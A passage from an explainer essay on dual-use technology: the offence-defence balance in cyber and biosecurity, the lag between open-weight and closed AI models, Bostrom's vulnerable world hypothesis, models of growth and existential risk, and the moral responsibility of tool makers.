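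Leaving out data also makes the model less helpful to scientists who design vaccines against human viruses. The protection is limited because Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can train it further. Researchers have shown that later training can restore at least some of the missing ability, and the developers can't prevent this or recall copies already downloaded. The omission is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model. Someone who did retrain it would have only a design, and would still need to get the DNA from suppliers, who may screen orders, and do the laboratory work.

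The American policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research of this kind unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. Instead, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. If a federally funded team wants to make a virus that a model has designed, the same rules will apply as if people had designed it.

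## Does the same progress help defenders as much as attackers?

The gaps in Evo 2's training data hinder vaccine designers as well as potential attackers. Most general tools are available to both attackers and defenders, so whether they make people safer depends on which side gains more.

Scholars discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending at a given level of technology. The idea comes from the study of war, where Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the ratio is three to one, which favours defence.

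Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. It suggests that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim is to shift the balance towards defence in any case. But anyone trying to do that needs to know which side a new tool will favour, and that can change as the tool improves.

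### Why might attackers gain first?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that some uses of the ratio of attack to defense spending tacitly assume it stays fixed as both sides spend more. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, a fixed ratio implies that the attacker needs $6 million to beat $2 million. They argue that doubling both sides' investment can change who wins. A better tool that both sides can use has much the same effect as extra investment, because each side gets more done for the same money.

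One of their models describes a ground invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one attacking division, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender they overcome. If each side has one division, the defender can post only a tenth of a division at each point, because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it and gets 0.8 of a division through. With two divisions each, 1.2 divisions get through. But with five each, the defender has half a division at every point, and nobody gets through.

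In what Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, growth in both sides' capabilities helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides are weak, the attacker can concentrate on gaps in the defence, but those gaps close once the defender can cover every point.

That second stage never comes if full coverage is impossible. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. If the attacker fires ten missiles, two get through on average, and if it fires 100, 20 get through. To stop them all, the ship would have to fire many more interceptors at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They therefore expect attackers with missiles to keep gaining as both sides build more.

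### A program with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find any given flaw with probability p, defenders independently find it with the same probability, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and defenders miss it, which has probability p(1 - p). On average they are left with

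100p(1 - p)

usable flaws. That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, and 9 again when p is 0.9. A tool that raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore helps attackers, while a further improvement to 0.9 helps defenders.

The result depends heavily on how many of the flaws defenders fix:

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
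|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix a share f of what they find, attackers are left with 100p(1 - fp) flaws. If f is half or less, that number keeps rising all the way to p = 1, so better search tools always help attackers. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws it had reported to them by November 2026, although they may fix many of the others later.

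The model also assumes that the two sides search independently, which makes defensive searching look almost pointless when p is low. When p is 0.1, attackers find ten flaws, and the defenders' work removes only one of them. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaws that defenders fix. AI could change this if both sides use similar models and so tend to find the same flaws. If they found exactly the same flaws and defenders fixed them all, attackers would have none left at any value of p.

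Two other assumptions make defenders look better off than they are. One is that nobody adds new flaws, though programmers write new code every day. The other is that defenders improve as fast as attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations that lag behind, points out that the hopeful long-run result requires companies to invest in defence. If attackers reach 0.9 while a company's own searching stays at 0.1, the attackers have 81 usable flaws.

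An average of nine flaws may also be too many, since an attacker may need only one. Even at p = 0.99, attackers have about one usable flaw on average and a 63% chance of having at least one. A single flaw often isn't enough to do serious damage, since well-defended systems have several layers of protection, but defenders who rely on finding flaws have to find very nearly all of them.

After using AI to search Firefox for flaws, Mozilla thinks defenders have a chance to win "decisively". Its post *The zero-days are numbered* says that makers of important software had long accepted that they couldn't get rid of every exploit, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less sure about the near future. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a burst of critical disclosures in October, predicts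 that the number of known flaws will keep rising for a long time before it levels off. Both could be right, because Firefox has a large security team and most software doesn't. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so it is hard to tell how close any program is to that leveling off.

### When does publishing help defenders?

Defenders often learn about a weakness from a publication that attackers can also read. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which side gains more.

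How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It does little for a state laboratory that could have made the discovery itself, or for someone who can't follow the paper. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on the form of publication. A scientific insight helps experts most, while finished code also helps people with much less skill.

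How much defenders benefit depends mainly on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Software is a favourable case because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix usually removes the flaw completely, and the maker can send it to users over the internet. Software flaws are also easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers may well find a flaw even if nobody publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think publishing flaws often improves security, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix.

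Flaws in physical locks are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, building by building. Publishing nuclear weapons technology may not help defenders at all, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

Biology is more like locks and bombs than software, because people can't be patched the way software can and vaccines are slow to develop and deliver. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of research. A paper explaining how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore help attackers long before it helps defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

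Software is easier to repair than the human body, but many old devices never get updates, and some protections against disease, such as clean indoor air and good masks, work against germs that nobody has identified yet. Attackers' costs also differ. Happe and colleagues observe that a biology laboratory is expensive to set up, while an off-the-shelf language model costs very little to use. Far more people can therefore afford a software attack than a biological one.

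Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that much AI research exposes weaknesses that are relatively hard to fix, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is tentative and concerns only security. A discovery that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

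### Do defenders get a head start?

The outcome of the 100-flaw example changes greatly if one side gets the better tool first. If defenders find each flaw with probability 0.9 while attackers are still at 0.1, attackers have only one usable flaw on average. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders might get such a lead in AI.

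Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year because chips and training methods improve. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, and that better methods for classifying images were halving the computing needed every nine months. If both trends applied to a $100 million model, someone could train an equally capable model three years later for about $2.2 million.

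When a capability gets cheaper, more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same $100 million also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. A developer that keeps spending heavily therefore stays ahead and usually discovers a dangerous capability before anyone else has it. During what they call the "critical period", before others catch up, the developer can warn governments and use its model to strengthen defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

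The head start has several limits. A developer may not notice that its model has a dangerous capability. It can also lose its lead if thieves copy the model or if it publishes the trained parameters. Followers catch up when further improvement stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Specialised models are a separate problem, because many more people can afford them. The original AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3.

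Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a lead helps much in fields where attackers have a strong natural advantage, such as biotechnology. Even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Better AI might still help defenders detect an outbreak or design a vaccine, but it can't shorten every clinical trial or deliver the doses.

### How long was the head start in 2026?

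Once an open-weight model matches an older closed model, anyone can use that capability without the developer's monitoring, so the time between the two releases is a rough measure of how long access stays monitored. In computer security, that gap has been months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, got a similar result for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

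The gap in general ability tends to be shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, while the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind in December.

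These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's earlier measurements, through most of 2025, showed a gap of six to ten months in security skills, so by its tests defenders now have less time. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Small changes like these could easily come from one company's release schedule.

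Pilz and colleagues were right that leaders would stay ahead, but the lead is short compared with the time many repairs take. If open-weight models matched Claude Mythos Preview six or seven months after its announcement in April, that would be in October or November, when most of the flaws it had helped to find were still unfixed. They may take longer, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April. Leading companies may also have had strong models for some time before releasing them, but this gives defenders more time only if the companies share what they learn.

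A capability can also be very cheap once it has spread. AISI calculated that, on security tasks both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### What conditions favour each side?

Defenders gain when they can repair a weakness faster than attackers can use it. Even in software, this has become harder. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from recent fixes to Firefox and to Windows, whose source code isn't public. Software makers can often shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering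 it. Vaccine makers have much less room to speed up. COVID-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, yet the first to win approval after a full trial took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome.

The number of targets matters because only some repairs protect everyone at once. A company that runs a website can fix it for all its users at the same time, while attackers can keep exploiting a flaw in a program installed by a million businesses until the last of them updates. Attackers can also try many targets and need to break into only one. Suppose an attacker has to get past ten layers of defence, with an even chance of being caught at each. Each attack has about a one in a thousand chance of success, but a thousand independent attacks have a 62% chance of at least one success. If attackers get faster and the chance of catching them at each layer falls from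 a half to a third, they need only 56 attacks for the same 62% chance.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a more detailed model to make a similar point about speed. A small change in how fast defenders detect attacks, relative to how fast attackers break through, can offset a huge change in the number of attacks. Defenders can slow attackers by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast data leaves a network, and attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. Extra layers also help. In the example above, 20 layers would hold off a million attacks about as well as ten hold off a thousand.

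How good a defence has to be depends on how much harm one failure can do. A bank that stops 99% of fraudulent payments can refund the rest and stay in business. Stopping 99% of attempts to start a pandemic would be much less reassuring, because a single successful attempt could spread the disease beyond its intended targets. So a tool that lowers the success rate of attacks may still be dangerous if it also leads to many more attempts or makes the successful ones worse.

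Early access to a model helps defenders only if they can fix their systems before attackers get it too. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and let selected security partners use it first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A large software company can fix many flaws in two weeks, but a small hospital that installs updates every few months would still be running the old software when the weights came out.

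## Does faster progress across the board make catastrophe more likely?

A hospital that is slow to update its software would be safer if attackers' tools stopped improving, or if better tools sped up its own repairs. General progress improves attackers' and defenders' tools at once, in every field, so people who worry about very large disasters disagree about whether to want more of it or less.

### Bostrom's urn

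In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy.

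Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. When Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", where a bomb needed only a battery, some metal and some glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the unemployed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Nobody could have collected all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

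The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop individuals and small groups reliably, even from acts that almost everyone condemns.
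- States have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

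The more harm each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still count as a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. If the same five people could release a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He also includes dangers that need no malice. Two states might each gain by striking first, or billions of people might each do a little damage that adds up, as with a much worse version of global warming. An experiment might also go wrong unexpectedly, as in 1954, when American scientists predicted that a bomb test would yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15.

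Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. We can't tell from the historical record, because even if each of a thousand major inventions had carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation, there would still have been a 37% chance of surviving them all.

### Policing the world

Bostrom sees four possible ways to avoid catastrophe if the hypothesis is true: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He rejects a complete halt to invention, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours holding back particular dangerous lines of work.

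Bostrom suggests that even if changing people's motives halved the "apocalyptic residual" (the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves), the risk from technologies like easily made nuclear weapons would fall by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, a thousand or a million. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across six powers of ten, halving the supply of attackers makes a difference in only 5% of cases, or 10% if the range is three powers of ten.

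That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check whatever it flags. He thinks a price of $140 per person per year may become realistic, which comes to a little over $1 trillion a year for everyone on Earth.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that such a world government would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have carried out many of the deadliest atrocities in history against their own people. A world government determined to stay in power would have reasons to crush dissent, suppress any invention that might create rivals, and keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Tabarrok also doubts that it would use its powers well, since governments mostly keep harmful farm subsidies that they could easily end.

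Bostrom would probably reply that he never claimed otherwise. He writes that he says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance because they are already well known, and that a full assessment would have to include them. But he also writes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require greatly increased policing and global governance, so it was reasonable for critics to assess that remedy. Whether the remedy is worth its risks depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 10% likely to be true, and that a global surveillance state is 20% likely to cause an equally bad disaster, should reject such a state even if it would prevent every other catastrophe.

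In his other argument, Tabarrok supposes that every black ball in the urn has an antidote, a white ball that makes it harmless, much as a vaccine protects against a virus. Drawing many balls at once would then make it more likely that a danger and its antidote come out together, and drawing faster would shorten the wait for the antidote when the danger comes first. He concludes that broad, rapid progress reduces risk.

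Drawing several balls at a time only slightly reduces the chance of meeting a danger before its antidote. If an urn holds 100 balls, including one danger and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time will meet the danger first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the danger still comes first 45% of the time, and the two come out together in one case in eleven. Drawing faster helps more, provided people can survive until the antidote appears. But inventing an antidote isn't the same as delivering it, as the slow repair of software flaws shows. When a reader raised this problem, Tabarrok replied that he defined an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to work even if both balls came out at once. This definition preserves the conclusion but makes it much harder to believe that every danger has an antidote. Bostrom explicitly allows for technologies that defences never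 catch up with.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, offers two ideas more as additions to Bostrom's policies than as a refutation. One is that, because technologies build on one another, he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. This idea has some support, since two virologists argued that earlier experiments had made the deadly mousepox result predictable. But a map of dangerous inventions would raise Szilard's problem again, because it would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look.

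Ćirković's other idea is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant share of the people who would want to end civilisation, so heavy surveillance could produce more of the attackers it is meant to catch. He supports this mostly with fiction and general scholarship on totalitarianism. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known real group with such aims, formed in democratic Japan, although the cult's own ideology might count as totalitarian. If, as Bostrom estimates, halving the number of willing attackers reduces the risk by only 5% or 10%, doubling it should add only a similar amount.

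### Would slower growth buy time?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens when technology reaches a certain level, not how quickly it gets there. If people will eventually invent something that causes a disaster they can't defend against, faster economic growth brings the disaster forward without making it more likely. Speed affects the chance of disaster only if it changes how well prepared people are when the danger arrives.

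In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, asked whether slower economic growth might lower that risk. He saw a race between developing AI that people could safely control and developing AI that they couldn't. He thought safety research depended on a long series of insights, each building on the last, while developers of unsafe AI could more easily divide the work among many people and use computing power to make up for gaps in understanding.

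Suppose safe AI requires 20 insights that must come in order, and each takes a year no matter how many people work on it. Unsafe AI requires 1,000 person-years of work that can be divided among any number of people. With 50 people on the unsafe project, both finish in 20 years. If a richer world puts 100 people on each, the unsafe project finishes in ten years and the safe one still takes 20. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather have until 2055 than until 2035. He was asking only whether a well-meaning person should hesitate before helping the economy grow, and was not proposing that anyone sabotage it.

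One reply was that growth mostly makes each person more productive instead of adding people. If a researcher with better tools can do two years' work in one, a long chain of insights also takes less time, and the argument no longer favours slower growth. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if growth attracts more researchers and computers without doing much to speed up thought. That may have been a fair guess about AI research in 2013, but it is harder to apply to every dangerous technology.

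Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, concluded instead that faster progress makes catastrophe less likely. Faster development might bring an engineered pandemic sooner, but it would also speed the arrival of the tools and wealth needed to manage one. If the danger appears at a certain level of technology and the remedy at a level 20% higher, the world is exposed for about nine years at 2% annual growth, and for less than five at 4%. Karnofsky also expected many of the worst dangers to be ones nobody had yet imagined, and thought a richer and more capable world would deal with surprises better.

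He made an exception for technologies that are especially likely to increase a risk, because speeding those up could do net harm. He also thought slower progress could be safer if people had identified a danger before it was technically possible and were already carrying out a promising plan to avert it, though he knew of no compelling example. Mirror life now looks like one, since scientists identified the danger well in advance and plan not to create it.

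Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, took a position between these two. He believed that most people underestimate how much economic and technological progress will improve life over the next few generations, but he denied that this made progress valuable in the very long run, because growth can't continue forever. He cited a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that even 1% of the present growth rate, kept up for 1% of the Sun's remaining life, would require each atom in the galaxy to be worth about 10^140 times as much as all of modern society. Once growth levels off, it makes little difference to later generations whether that happened a century sooner.

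Christiano argued that people now create nearly all the dangers that could permanently alter the future, so faster progress brings problems forward at almost the same rate as solutions. If the world of 1900 had magically replaced the world of 1800, people would have enjoyed the nineteenth century more, and then the same things would have happened 100 years early. On this view, faster progress benefits the people alive at the time but does little to prevent catastrophe. He thought the balance between creating and solving problems mattered much more than the overall pace.

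Brian Tomasik is more pessimistic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He suggests, as a rough rule with many exceptions, that advancing technology may do more harm than good, because it can arrive before people have worked out how to use it. If people in the Middle Ages had advanced fast enough to build general AI, they would have had far worse institutions and less understanding to control it with. He compares the world to a crystal, which has fewer defects if it grows slowly.

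He is less sure about economic growth than about technology. Trade and prosperity may promote peace, democracy and concern for the future, but he notes that these benefits may come from being rich rather than from getting rich quickly. He thinks the important factor is how much wisdom the world has when it reaches a given level of technology. Waiting would help only if wisdom kept growing in the meantime, and he admits that another cold war could make things worse. Such a war could slow the economy while speeding up military research, so the growth rate is a poor guide to how fast danger is approaching.

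### The area under the curve

Economists have tried to state the disagreement precisely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider only human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which is a much higher bar than Bostrom's 15%. They begin with the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of such a catastrophe per year. The total of δ over all future years is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is

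S = e^(-X)

At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 90%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite.

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. A world that takes 100 years to pass through a dangerous range at a risk of 0.1% a year has about a 90% chance of getting through. If it moves twice as fast, it is exposed for only 50 years and its chance rises to about 95%. The yearly risk may go up at first, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but the total risk goes down. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky". Under this assumption, stopping is the worst choice because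 any constant hazard rate above zero eventually ends in disaster.

That argument doesn't explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption in return for safety, whether by banning risky products or by paying for things such as pandemic detection. Their hazard function is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and c is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly technology raises the danger. If α is 1, doubling A with the same policy doubles the hazard rate. The exponent β measures how well sacrifices work. If β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. They assume that β is greater than α, so a society that gets richer can hold its consumption steady, spend all the extra on safety and end up safer than before.

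Whether a society chooses to do this depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is above 1, people who are already rich gain little from more consumption but have a lot to lose by dying, so they spend more and more on safety, and the hazard rate rises and then falls. When γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate never falls fast enough, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Economists commonly estimate γ to be above 1. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier version of this idea, a model by Charles Jones in which a society that grows rich enough will "pivot to safety".

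Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with α at 1, β at 2, γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1%. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now would skip a decade of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger lasts so long. The hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

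The example also requires enormous sacrifices. Once its safety policy is well under way, the share of possible consumption that society keeps falls by about 1.2% a year. If society gave up nothing at the start, it would be giving up about 70% after a century. Consumption still grows, but at 0.8% a year instead of 2%. The paper stresses that the model is not an argument for leaving technology unregulated. Faster growth helps largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

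Real governments may not behave this way. In an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to an early draft, arguing that states build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The first version of the model was also less hopeful in some cases. In 2020 Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be impossible to avoid if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

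### Does danger come from years or from discoveries?

All of this assumes that danger depends on how long the world spends at a risky level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because someone might use them in any year they exist. But some dangers come from the act of discovery, which they call transition risk. Before the first nuclear test, scientists at Los Alamos had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. If the test had done so, the disaster would have happened at once, and faster progress in the following decades would not have prevented it.

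To allow for transition risk, they add the speed of technological development, s, to the hazard function:

δ = c × A^α × s^ζ × x^β

The new exponent, ζ, determines how strongly the yearly risk responds to speed. If policy stays the same and the world covers the same range of technologies twice as fast, the results are:

| Value of ζ | Yearly risk | Time exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | Halved |
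| 1 | Doubled | Halved | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Halved | Doubled |

When ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk. When ζ is 1, every discovery carries its own fixed chance of disaster, so the speed of progress affects when a disaster might happen but not how likely it is. When ζ is above 1, discoveries made close together are more dangerous than the same discoveries spread out, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before the next arrives. Faster progress increases the total risk only in this last case.

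A good safety policy would move that dividing line, because people facing more danger at once have more reason to pay for protection. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the line moves from 1 to 5, at least for brief accelerations once protection has begun. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this because, in their equation, one safety measure covers every experiment under way. That is roughly true of testing sewage for new germs, but not of protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

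Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose that at today's speed the existing danger adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk, and new discoveries with a ζ of 2 add another 0.1. Going twice as fast gives 0.05 plus 0.2, and going half as fast gives 0.2 plus 0.05. Either way the total rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so today's speed is the safest. If the existing danger were four times as large, the safest speed would be twice today's. At speeds near zero, the existing danger lasts almost forever, so some progress is always safer than almost none. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and "may easily be high".

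They link Bostrom's urn with transition risk, but easily built nuclear weapons would be mostly a state risk, because they would destroy cities throughout the years in which anyone could build one, not at the moment of discovery. The same is true of most misuse, which is why Sotos's model counts the risk year by year. This makes Karnofsky's side of the argument stronger than the urn suggests, but only if later technology or wealth ends the danger.

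Some protections may instead depend on how much time passes. Treaties take time to negotiate, and institutions take time to earn trust, whatever the growth rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an example in which safeguards improve as years pass and technology only adds danger, so speeding up technology enough reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. This is close to the world that Yudkowsky and Tomasik fear, and economic theory cannot show how much of real safety depends on the passage of time.

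People also disagree about whose future counts. A commenter in the discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that if the risk is low now and would become very high before it fell, stopping might be better than pushing on. For example, a world might have to choose between staying where it is, with a yearly risk of one in 10,000, and spending the next century in a period it has a 50% chance of surviving, followed by complete safety. If it stays, it has a 99% chance of surviving the century but almost no chance of lasting 100,000 years. People who care mainly about their children and grandchildren should want to stop, while people who give equal weight to everyone who might ever live should want to go on.

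## Is the maker of a general tool responsible for its misuse?

Engineers and scientists decide whether to make particular tools, but many of them believe that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what they do with it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the fullest defence of this belief in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). He argues that objects don't contain values, because only people can value anything. If a critic claims that a bridge embodies its designer's prejudices, Pitt asks where in the bridge they are, since the plans show only shapes and materials. He likewise places the blame for a shooting on the person who fired the gun.

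Few philosophers defend this view as openly as Pitt does, according to Heyndels. The best-known case against it is an older paper, Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argued that machines and structures can embody "specific forms of power and authority". Sometimes a design settles a dispute within a community. Winner's example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses and the poor and Black visitors who relied on them to reach the beach. Other technologies seem to require a certain kind of politics. Winner thought the atomic bomb was one, because a state that owns it needs a strict chain of command to control it.

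The bridges were a poor example. Later scholars pointed out that parkway rules already excluded buses, and that buses reached the beach by other roads. But Winner's general point doesn't depend on Moses's motives, because a low bridge stops tall vehicles whatever its designer wanted.

Pitt could accept that, and Winner's argument doesn't require objects to have views of their own. Responsibility can arise because a design makes some uses easier than others and the designer can often tell which. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, notes that neutrality seems to excuse inventors, but that guns make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. David Morrow gave an economic version of this reply in a debate with Pitt, which Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) review in *The Ethics of Technology*. He argued that a new tool changes how much money or effort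 each option takes, so it can lead to bad results even if nobody who uses it has bad aims. With better nets, for example, every fishing crew can be tempted to catch a little more until there are no fish left.

Neither side says much about tools with no typical use. Hähnel mentions the coffee machine, which people could misuse in many ways, though everybody knows it is for making coffee. A programming language has no such obvious purpose. Pitt's view gives the language's makers no guidance beyond blaming the users. Anyone who follows Winner and asks which uses the design favours may find that it makes nearly everything slightly easier.

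The makers of even a very general tool still choose its settings. The Concept virus, for example, was written in the programming language built into Microsoft Word. Such viruses spread so well because Word ran certain programs as soon as someone opened the document containing them. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking these programs by default in files from the internet, while office workers could still automate their own letters. It would have been unfair to blame Microsoft for everything people wrote in the language, but Microsoft chose to let programs start automatically, and the effect was fairly easy to predict once the first viruses had appeared.

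### Double effect

Makers who admit that their tools will do some harm can still say that they don't intend it. The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, explains when that defence works. Suzanne Uniacke sets it out in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013). An act with a bad effect that the person foresees is permissible if it meets four conditions:

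- The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
- The person doesn't intend the bad effect.
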